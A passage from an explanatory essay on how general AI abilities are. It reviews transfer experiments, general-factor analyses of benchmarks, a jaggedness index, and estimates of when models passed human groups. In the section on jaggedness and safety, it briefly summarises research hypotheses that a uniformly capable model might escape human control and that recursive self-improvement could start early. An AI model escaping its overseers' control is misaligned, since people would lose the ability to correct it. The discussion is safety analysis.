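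Hanson does better on the older dispute about whether knowledge or architecture matters more. GPT-3 had almost the same architecture as GPT-2, but it had over a hundred times as many weights and was trained on far more text, which fits Hanson's view that knowledge matters more. Yudkowsky was right that entering facts by hand, as Cyc did, was the wrong way to supply knowledge. GPT-3 picked up its facts with a general learning method.

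Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made a more detailed forecast in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. He expected companies to automate one task after another until AI services covered nearly everything, including the development of new services. The collection would then be generally intelligent even if no single service was. In slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that "automated service development is general intelligence".

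Developers built a broad model first and then narrowed it for particular jobs with prompts, fine-tuning and access to tools, whereas Drexler thought they would best achieve broad abilities by combining narrow ones. The resulting products still look much as he expected. One company may sell a coding agent, a research assistant and a customer-service agent that all run on the same model, and a large project may use several such agents in different roles. The models also use search engines, calculators and other specialised software, which supports Hanson's view too. Drexler had noticed that translation programs already learned from open-ended text, and that wide knowledge of the world could help a system with a narrow job. He also argued that learning and competence are separable, as they are in language models. GPT-4 could pass exams in dozens of subjects although, as OpenAI put it, the model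 "does not learn from experience".

### Does training in one subject improve the others?

If one ability underlies a model's performance in every subject, training the model on mathematics should also make it better at programming or science. Several recent experiments tested this, with mixed results.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) took two copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained them further on mathematics problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, in which it tried the problems and software rewarded it when the final answer was right. The other learned to imitate worked solutions written by a larger model.

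| Test (score in %) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitating solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Conversation, instructions and everyday facts (average of four tests) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics and science. The first also improved at programming, while the second got worse at it and lost more than half its score on the tests of conversation, following instructions and everyday facts. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 models from other developers, where the training method predicted transfer better than model size did. Gains in mathematics can therefore carry over to other tasks, but a model can also gain nearly as much in mathematics while getting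 worse elsewhere.

It is also uneven. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of a smaller Qwen model, each on 5,000 problems from mathematics, science, logic or a mixed set of puzzles, and then tested every copy in all four domains. The logic problems were "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who.

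Training on logic raised the mathematics score by 24 percentage points, almost as much as the 26 points from training on mathematics. Training on science raised it by 21 points, and training on puzzles by 18. Mathematics training raised the logic score only from 21% to 30%, while logic training raised it to 98%. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had included a lot of mathematics and few problems like these puzzles, so almost any practice brought out mathematical ability the model already had. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) supports this explanation. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

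Some apparent transfer may just be a model learning to give answers in the required form. Yang and colleagues used a science test with four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. Their model started at around 10%, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. Mathematics training raised the score to 20%, which is still worse than guessing and therefore poor evidence that the model had learned to reason better about science. The experiment by Huan and colleagues is more convincing because their model began well above the guessing rate.

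Other researchers have looked for transfer in pretraining. Many developers believe that code teaches models to reason, and earlier studies found that adding code to the training text improved reasoning in other subjects. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) pretrained models from scratch on 10 trillion tokens, then repeated the training without pure code or without mathematics. They kept the total amount of text constant by using more of everything else.

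The models trained on pure code scored 14% lower in mathematics, on average, than those that were not. They did about as well as the others on simple school problems but 47% worse on olympiad problems. Training on mathematics text improved results on competitive programming by up to 37%, but lowered them by 17% on a test of predicting what code will do. Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies found a benefit because they counted mixtures of code and explanation as code. Their own experiment kept such mixtures in the training text throughout.

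When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, they filled the gap partly with additional mathematics, so these figures show only that code helped less than the text that replaced it, not that it is useless for mathematics. A person's study time is also limited, but if there were one underlying ability, as in the classical picture, we would expect the benefits of hard technical material to spread further than this. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports an equally uneven pattern in small models, where a higher share of code was associated with worse common sense about physical situations and somewhat better common sense about social ones.

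### Coverage or generality

Breadth could also come from learning each subject separately. People have written about almost every subject, so a model that learned this way could look just as broad as one with a single general ability. This explanation is particularly plausible for exams because publishers produce textbooks, practice papers and model answers for them. OpenAI could remove questions that GPT-4 had already seen, but not the many similar ones. If this explanation is right, the model will fail on questions that its training text doesn't cover.

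Defenders of generality reply that models can handle combinations that nobody has written down. A thousand topics, a hundred kinds of document and fifty languages make five million combinations, and a model can produce a passable example of most of them. GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sentence after seeing one definition. OpenAI had filtered GPT-2's training text to leave only English, but about 10 megabytes of French got through, and the model could translate between the two languages to some extent. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this flexibility as a form of learning on the fly, since models can adapt to tasks nobody explicitly trained them for.

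The reply refutes the idea that a model only looks up stored passages, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Defenders of the coverage explanation can accept that models recombine what they know and still hold that everything they combine must be in the training text. Brown and colleagues left the question open for GPT-3, writing that their term for its few-shot ability covered both learning a new task from the prompt and recognising one from training.

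To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary how much text about a domain a model is trained on and keep everything else the same. If coverage explains breadth, performance should follow the amount of relevant text, and a model that is excellent elsewhere should do little better than a weak one in a domain missing from its training data. If a general ability explains breadth, the stronger model should do well in that domain immediately or after a few examples. A newly invented game or artificial language is a good test if its rules are no harder than those of familiar ones. Researchers can also remove a subject from pretraining, but it is difficult to remove completely. Even after Zhao and colleagues took out their mathematics collection, some mathematics presumably remained in the web pages and books.

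Some results suggest that different subjects share underlying structure. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), networks trained on exercises defined by a computer program before they trained on ordinary text. Programs tuned for two kinds of planning puzzle, stacking blocks and pushing crates, prepared the networks for language as effectively as programs tuned for language did. The puzzles contain no facts about the topics in the text, so coverage of those topics can't explain the benefit. A more likely explanation is that both tasks require the network to handle nested structures and keep track of changing situations. Skill at learning may also carry over between subjects. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), a model that had practised using a teacher's comments on mathematics problems also became better at using feedback on its code.

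The knights-and-knaves result only weakly favours coverage, because Yang and colleagues did not measure how many such puzzles were in the model's pretraining data. It fits less well with a strong learning core. The model went through its 5,000 logic puzzles fifteen times, with eight attempts at each puzzle per pass, for a total of 600,000 attempts before it reached 98%. A person can start solving the easier ones as soon as someone explains the rules.

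## Whether a model's abilities rise together

In the transfer experiments, researchers retrained one model and looked for effects in other subjects. Researchers can also look for a single underlying ability by comparing many models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If one ability drives performance in every subject, a model that does better than others at mathematics should also do better at programming and at interpreting images.

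Psychologists have asked the same question about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to general intelligence. Statisticians use the more neutral term "general factor" for a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Such a dimension need not correspond to any one thing inside a person or a model.

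### How principal component analysis works

Researchers often use principal component analysis to look for a general factor. The method replaces many benchmark scores with a few weighted sums of them. The table shows the scores of four invented models on three benchmarks, with the results of the analysis in the last two columns.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Vision | First component | Second component |
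|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 35 | 55 | −1.83 | −0.63 |
| B | 40 | 55 | 45 | −0.77 | 1.26 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 65 | 0.29 | −0.63 |
| D | 80 | 65 | 75 | 2.32 | 0 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Model D's 80 in mathematics becomes 1.34, because the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 22.4. Every benchmark now has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, so the three have a total variance of 3.
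2. Calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates. Mathematics has a correlation of 0.8 with coding and 0.8 with vision, but coding and vision have a correlation of only 0.4.
3. Find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights turn out to be 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the others. This sum is the first component. It has a variance of 2.35, or 78% of the total.
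4. Find the weighted sum that varies most among those that have no correlation with the first component. Its weights are 0 for mathematics, 0.71 for coding and −0.71 for vision, and it accounts for 20% of the variance. A third component accounts for the last 2%.

All the weights in the first component are positive, so a model gets a high score on it by being good at everything. The second component measures how much better a model is at coding than at vision. Model B has the highest score on it because it is second best at coding and worst at vision.

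A large first component mostly means that the benchmarks correlate. If every pair of K benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would account for (1 + (K − 1)r)/K of the variance. With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, it would account for 73%.

### One large component and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran this analysis on real models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar cases. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, with 0.30 for a test of graduate-level science, 0.28 for competition mathematics and 0.23 for fixing faults in real software.

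The second component was barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools, and negative weights on two visual benchmarks and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The five models with the highest scores on this component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest all came from OpenAI.

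A later study found something similar to this weak component, which could easily be an accident if it appeared in only one dataset. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary benchmark scores to predict how well fifteen newer models would carry out the separate steps of simulated banking tasks, such as choosing an action or recovering from an error. The Claude models tended to do better than predicted, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse.

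Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another mathematics test. This agreement is the justification for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 59 benchmarks into one number per model.

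### Models released years apart

The main problem with these figures is that they mix old and new models. In a primary school, children with bigger feet are better at spelling because they tend to be older and have had more lessons. Similarly, a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any benchmark. If a sample includes both, the benchmarks will correlate even if the abilities they measure are unrelated. Epoch AI warns about this in its own correlations.

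In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the table was empty. For the 19 models with complete scores on five of the benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. To try to remove the effect of time, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. The first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, and every pair of benchmarks was still positively correlated, so models that scored well for their date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

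In tests of people, the first component usually accounts for 40–60% of the variance. The higher figure for models doesn't mean their intelligence is more general than people's. A wide range of ability makes test scores correlate more strongly, and Krakauer's sample ran from Llama 2, a 2023 model with the lowest overall score, to much stronger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview. His five benchmarks were also all text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics, science or code.

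Krakauer also thinks that the general factor has been weakening. He split the models into three periods and analysed their scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after that, when developers began to release models trained to reason at length before answering. But the last period contains only four models. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of the benchmarks, where small differences in score are a poor guide to ability. When Krakauer instead added models to a single pool one by one, the first component always accounted for at least 90% of the variance.

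He found another sign of specialisation by removing the first component, the general factor, from the five-benchmark data. Seven of the ten correlations were then negative, and the average was −0.24. Removing the general factor alone gives an average of about −0.25 for five benchmarks with equal weights, because each model's remaining scores must roughly cancel out. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Hard mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic still correlated with writing short programs.

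Newer models show a similar general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance. A related method, factor analysis, considers only the variance that benchmarks have in common. The largest factor's share was 74.5% by that method, and it fell to 59.6% after Zhu adjusted for release date. The sample was too small to rule out a true fall of zero.

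Zhu also tested how well a model's other results predict its score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, a model's average on the other eleven benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in its score. Release date and scale alone accounted for 46%, so the average added a good deal of information beyond those two. Replacing the average with three separate factors raised the figure to 81%, so one number predicted scores nearly as well as three. The test was easier than it could have been, because the eleven always included the other three benchmarks of professional work.

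A model's size has much the same effect as its date. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined results on 19 language and reasoning tasks and found a dominant factor that seemed to be largely a stand-in for size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

These corrections can also remove too much. Larger networks and newer training methods may improve a model's abilities in general, as someone who believes in a single underlying ability would expect. Correcting for size or date removes some of that improvement. So although the raw figures probably overstate how closely abilities are linked, the corrected ones may understate it.

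### One factor, three or eight

Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. As Krakauer reports, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found in 2024 that a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 tests. They preferred the term "general achievement" to "general intelligence" because the factor looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

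*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. Burnell and colleagues interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the basic skill of predicting text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, so one ability can improve while another declines. However, the study covered few models, and the three factors fitted the data rather poorly. A more recent study, which Zhu cites, found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

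The number of factors found depends partly on the researcher's rule for dropping small factors and partly on how the researcher scales the scores. Kearns found that his dominant factor split into two of similar size when he corrected for guessing and stretched out the differences near the ends of the scale. But all of these studies found positive correlations, and they differ only in how they divide what underlies those correlations into factors.

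### Why the scores move together

There are at least two explanations for the general factor, and Epoch AI distinguishes them by imagining two worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work at once.

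Benchmark scores would look much the same whether improving one ability improves the others or developers improve each ability separately. A rich school can hire good teachers in every subject, so its pupils will do better than a poor school's in both physics and French, even if physics lessons don't improve their French. Similarly, a company with more computing power, data and engineers can build models that beat a smaller company's on every benchmark.

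Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums developers spend on specialised training data are stronger evidence, since in a deep world they would need less of it. But a developer might buy such data for one industry and find that it helps in others. The transfer experiments suggest that reality is somewhere between the two worlds, because training on mathematics sometimes improved programming and sometimes harmed it.

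A better test would be a benchmark of something that no developer had trained for. In a deep world, the models that lead on other benchmarks would lead on this one too. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure that any task is new to a model.

The generality claim depends on something like the deep world. In a contingent world, AI could still become good at most things, but that breadth would come from continued investment. As Epoch AI puts it, every percentage point on every benchmark "must be paid for".

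### An index of jaggedness

Even a general factor that accounted for all the variance would not show that a model's abilities resemble a person's. Principal component analysis compares models only with one another, while jaggedness describes how they differ from people. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written by a team at Google DeepMind, proposed an index of jaggedness as a method for others to apply.

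For each task i, the index compares the model's score x<sub>i</sub> with the average μ<sub>i</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>i</sub> of a group of people:

z<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>)/σ<sub>i</sub>

A z-score of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the people's average, which is better than about 98% of them if their scores follow a bell curve. Some models are so far above people on some tasks that a single z-score would swamp the rest. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the scores at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores z′<sub>i</sub> across N tasks:

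J = √[Σ(z′<sub>i</sub> − z̄′)²/N]

where z̄′ is their average. J is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can never exceed C.

Morris and colleagues illustrated the method with two versions of Google's Gemini. The tasks were AIME 2025, a mathematics contest marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from examples.

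| | People: average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8%) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the average contestant in mathematics but well below the average person on the puzzles. Its successor improved at both, but much more on the puzzles, so J fell by 0.6.

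With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores, and a different pair of tasks could have given a very different result. The two tasks also use different human comparison groups. Morris and colleagues describe the AIME students as experts, because they qualify by doing well in an earlier contest, but compare the puzzle scores with those of people in general. Most adults would get few AIME questions right. If the comparison group for mathematics had been ordinary adults and both models had reached the limit of 3, J would have been 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

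The index also hides how far above people a model is. A perfect score on AIME gives a z-score of only 2.50, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already close to it, so its successor could not score much higher. Part of the fall in J comes from this ceiling. Clipping the z-scores has a similar effect. A model with unclipped z-scores of 3, 10 and 50 would have a J of 0, although its lead over people would be very uneven. As models pass the limit on more tasks, J will fall towards 0 even if their abilities are not becoming more even.

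### What jaggedness might mean for safety

Morris and colleagues suggest that safety researchers track both the general level of a model's abilities, which they call the floor, and the spikes that rise above it. Researchers who track only the floor could miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid. A rising floor also matters because complicated attacks usually require several skills. A biological attack, for example, takes reasoning and practical planning as well as knowledge of biology.

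They see dangers in both uneven and even models. A model with superhuman skill in one field and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. But an uneven model may have to rely on people for things it can't do, which would make it less likely than an even one to escape their control. They also expect uneven models to tend to complement human workers, while even models might replace workers quite suddenly once the models became cheap enough.

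If both arguments are right, a high J could be good or bad news depending on which abilities are high and which are low, so J alone isn't enough to rank models by risk. Morris and colleagues single out coding and AI research, since a model that was especially strong in these areas might speed up the development of its successors while it was still weak elsewhere. Recursive self-improvement could then begin before any AI had reached the human level in every ability. So far these are hypotheses, and the team calls for research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

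### A perfect general factor in a jagged model

A strong general factor and a large J can exist side by side. Suppose that a developer releases three models a year apart, with these invented z-scores relative to people:

| Model | Exam questions | Coding | Visual puzzles | Learning a new game | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −1 | 1.58 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1.58 |
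| Third | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1.58 |

Each model beats the one before it by exactly one standard deviation on every task, so any two tasks have a correlation of 1 across the models, and the first component accounts for 100% of the variance. Yet J stays at 1.58, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The second model matches people on average, but it is better than about 98% of them at exam questions and worse than about 98% at learning a new game.

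Every score in the table is the sum of two numbers, z<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + d<sub>j</sub>, where a<sub>i</sub> is the general level of model i and d<sub>j</sub> is how much easier task j is for models than for people. The analysis of components starts by subtracting each benchmark's average, which removes d<sub>j</sub>, so the correlations depend only on a<sub>i</sub>. Calculating J instead involves subtracting each model's average, which removes a<sub>i</sub>, so J depends only on d<sub>j</sub>.

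We therefore can't tell from the general factor whether AI will pass people at most things at about the same time. In this example, d<sub>j</sub> ranges from 2 for exam questions to −2 for learning a new game. If the models keep improving by one standard deviation a year, they will reach the human average at exam questions four years before they reach it at new games, even though all their progress comes from a single ability. Defenders of the classical theory can cite the correlations as evidence of a general ability. To predict that AI will pass people at most tasks within a short time, they would also have to show that d<sub>j</sub> varies little from task to task or that the general level rises very quickly.

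### Profiles of real models

Some real models seem to share a pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, tested six models from Google and OpenAI on about 19,500 questions. Two language models had rated how much each question demanded of various mental capabilities, and the researchers used these ratings to estimate each tested model's level on eight of those capabilities. All six profiles had a similar shape, and levels differed much more between capabilities than between models.

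On a logarithmic scale, the models averaged 5.6 for factual knowledge and about 4 for language and for social understanding, but only 2.0 for planning actions and 0.3 for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was an exception in planning, where it reached 4.3 and the next best model reached 2.4. The stronger models were only slightly ahead in knowledge and language, and stood out mainly in planning and in combining information.

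The size of these gaps depends heavily on the ratings. The models correctly answered 59% of the questions that required factual knowledge and 46% of those that required object permanence, a much smaller difference than the estimated levels suggest. The researchers also had no human results for comparison, so their profiles show what the six models have in common but not how much they differ from people.

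*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of factor analysis of human test results. Each of ten broad abilities is worth up to 10 points, so a total of 100 would mean AGI. The paper uses this system to score two of OpenAI's models.

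| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the gains were uneven. Reasoning gained seven points and mathematics six, while three abilities gained nothing. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1, so by this measure GPT-5's scores were no more even than GPT-4's. Both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience.

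These scores are capped at the level of a well-educated adult, so GPT-5's 10 points for mathematics don't show how far it exceeded that level. Some of the zeros also reflect what a product could take as input rather than how well it could think. The version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues scored could not process images or sound, so part of the later gain came from adding new kinds of input. The researchers also chose equal weights, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

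Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile because a high total score can hide a serious gap. A model could score 90 and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. Developers can partly make up for this by putting a large amount of text, such as all the code in a project, into the prompt each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that these make a model look more general than it is. Rereading all that text takes a lot of computation, and they expect it to fail on work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

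## When language models passed average people and experts

To find out when AI models passed people at something, researchers need scores for both on the same tasks. In 2026, some researchers began adding people to the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for each model.

### How the index works

Most benchmarks become too easy within one to three years, so models from different years have seldom taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method that the index uses to compare them anyway. They applied it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve:

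score(m, b) = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

A model scores 50% when its capability, C<sub>m</sub>, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D<sub>b</sub>. The slope α<sub>b</sub> is steep for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard, because a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

Nobody knows the capabilities or difficulties in advance, so a computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once. This is possible because different benchmarks have been taken by some of the same models. Suppose that every slope is 1 and that an easy test has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 50% on it, so its capability is also 0. A newer model scores 88% on the easy test, so its capability is 2. It scores 27% on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3, one unit above the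 model's capability. The newest model has taken only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 4, four units above the old model's, although the two have no test in common.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. The published index uses larger numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI shows which benchmark results go with each score. GPT-4, at 126, got 92% on school word problems and 1% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. GPT-5 got 87% on the mock contest and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems.

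### People as extra models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) treats groups of people as additional models. The lab collected human scores from earlier studies, sorted them by expertise and fitted them along with the models' scores.

| Group | Estimated capability | When the best models reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people (mostly paid online workers) | 0.55 | December 2022 |
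| Skilled generalists (educated people outside their own field) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts (PhD level, in their own field) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | no date given |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The forecast extends a straight line through the scores of the three best models at each date. Its 95% interval runs from May 2027 to March 2028.

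By these estimates, AI took 29 months to go from the level of average people to that of domain experts, and will take just under five years to reach that of top performers from the same starting point. In chess, progress from average to top players took about 21 years, from 1984 to 2005. Language models are crossing the upper part of the human range about four times as fast as chess programs did, but far more slowly than in Yudkowsky's bold prediction of weeks or hours.

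However, the human scores are weak evidence. Most groups have only two to four results. The top performers have two: 90% on hard school-level mathematics problems, by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 90% by a leading player of a game about guessing where photographs were taken. The forecast's interval doesn't include uncertainty about where top performers belong on the scale. One of the skilled generalists' results comes from a single computer science PhD student, who scored 40% on the same mathematics problems as the medallist.

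One reader objected that the claims could not be true because average people and experts still have jobs. The lab replied that the results apply only to closed-ended technical questions, on which the experts scored lower than the models.

### The eight missing benchmarks

The lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks before it calculated these dates, because they are easy for people and were hard for models:

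- ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles
- VPCT, a test of predicting how objects will move
- SimpleBench, a set of trick questions
- TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions
- HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA and WinoGrande, which mostly test common sense

When the lab put tests such as VPCT back into the index, average people scored higher than both skilled generalists and domain experts. The index treats a test as harder the more models struggle with it. Models struggle with VPCT, so people who do well on it get high scores, and three volunteers had answered every question correctly. Researchers had given tests of this kind mainly to ordinary people, and the hard science tests mainly to experts. On this version of the scale, an improving model would pass the experts before it passed the average person.

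Missing data caused part of the problem. The lab tried assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above average people, but average people still ranked higher than seemed plausible. No amount of human data would fully solve the problem, because a single scale can't represent two groups that each beat the other on different tasks. Most people do very well on simple visual puzzles and little better than guessing on graduate-level science, and many models show the reverse pattern.

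### Four abilities instead of one

In August 2026 the lab replaced the single scale with four. Each model or human group now has four abilities, and each benchmark weights them differently, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also restored the eight missing benchmarks and named each ability based on the benchmarks that depended on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models in August 2026 | Forecast |
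|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate-level science, FrontierMath | Above every human group | Already passed |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks with software tools | About level with skilled generalists | Past committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts | Past domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028 |
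| Older question answering | OpenBookQA and similar tests | Unknown, since nobody had run these tests on the newest models | None |

Models had therefore passed top performers in one area at least a year before the forecast date of October 2027. The lab gave an 85% to 95% probability that they were ahead of the various human groups in scientific knowledge. AI has also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which few top performers ever do. But part of the difference comes from the new method, which ranks every model since 2023 above all the human groups in scientific knowledge. The lab thinks this reflects how widely models can recall facts more than their ability to do science. On one set of chemistry questions, for example, domain experts scored 43% and the best model 81%.

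The other dates are less certain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the calculation gave inconsistent answers until the lab added assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, so the experts' higher rank on visual puzzles partly results from that assumption. Even then, four of the ten runs reached a different solution, in which models were about to pass every human group at agentic work but were still below average people in fluid intelligence.

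### Eighteen scales and a school test

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", avoids a weakness of the index, whose scores all change when new models or benchmarks are added. Its developers had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each level on these scales has a written description, and on most of the knowledge scales, level 1 corresponds to elementary school, level 3 to high school and level 5 to graduate study. A model's level on a scale is roughly the difficulty at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions that are no harder on any other scale.

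The lab used ADeLe to compare language models with 13-to-14-year-old students on 183 questions from TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. It defined an imaginary student who solves every question that at least 20% of real students solved and fails all the others. This student is roughly at the edge of the top fifth, although a real one would be less consistent. Models reached this level between mid-2023 and mid-2024 in all seven groups of abilities that the lab could compare. Since then, the best of the 21 models in the data have passed level 5 on every scale.

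These crossings are much closer together than those in the four-ability model, and they fit the generality claim better. But ADeLe uses only text, without images or software tools, so it leaves out the kinds of task where models lag furthest behind people. It also has no questions above level 5, so the highest scores are extrapolated from questions that are easy for the models. The data include no Claude models.

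### Forecasting contests

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison. People and AI systems can answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers, so no model can have seen them in training. The forecasting website Metaculus has run such contests since 2024, on questions like how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) explains how it compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on a separate set of questions, so that they can't qualify through luck on the questions that count. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the median forecast of each team. The bots' score is then

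100 × ln(b/p)

where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%.

| Contest | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
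| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

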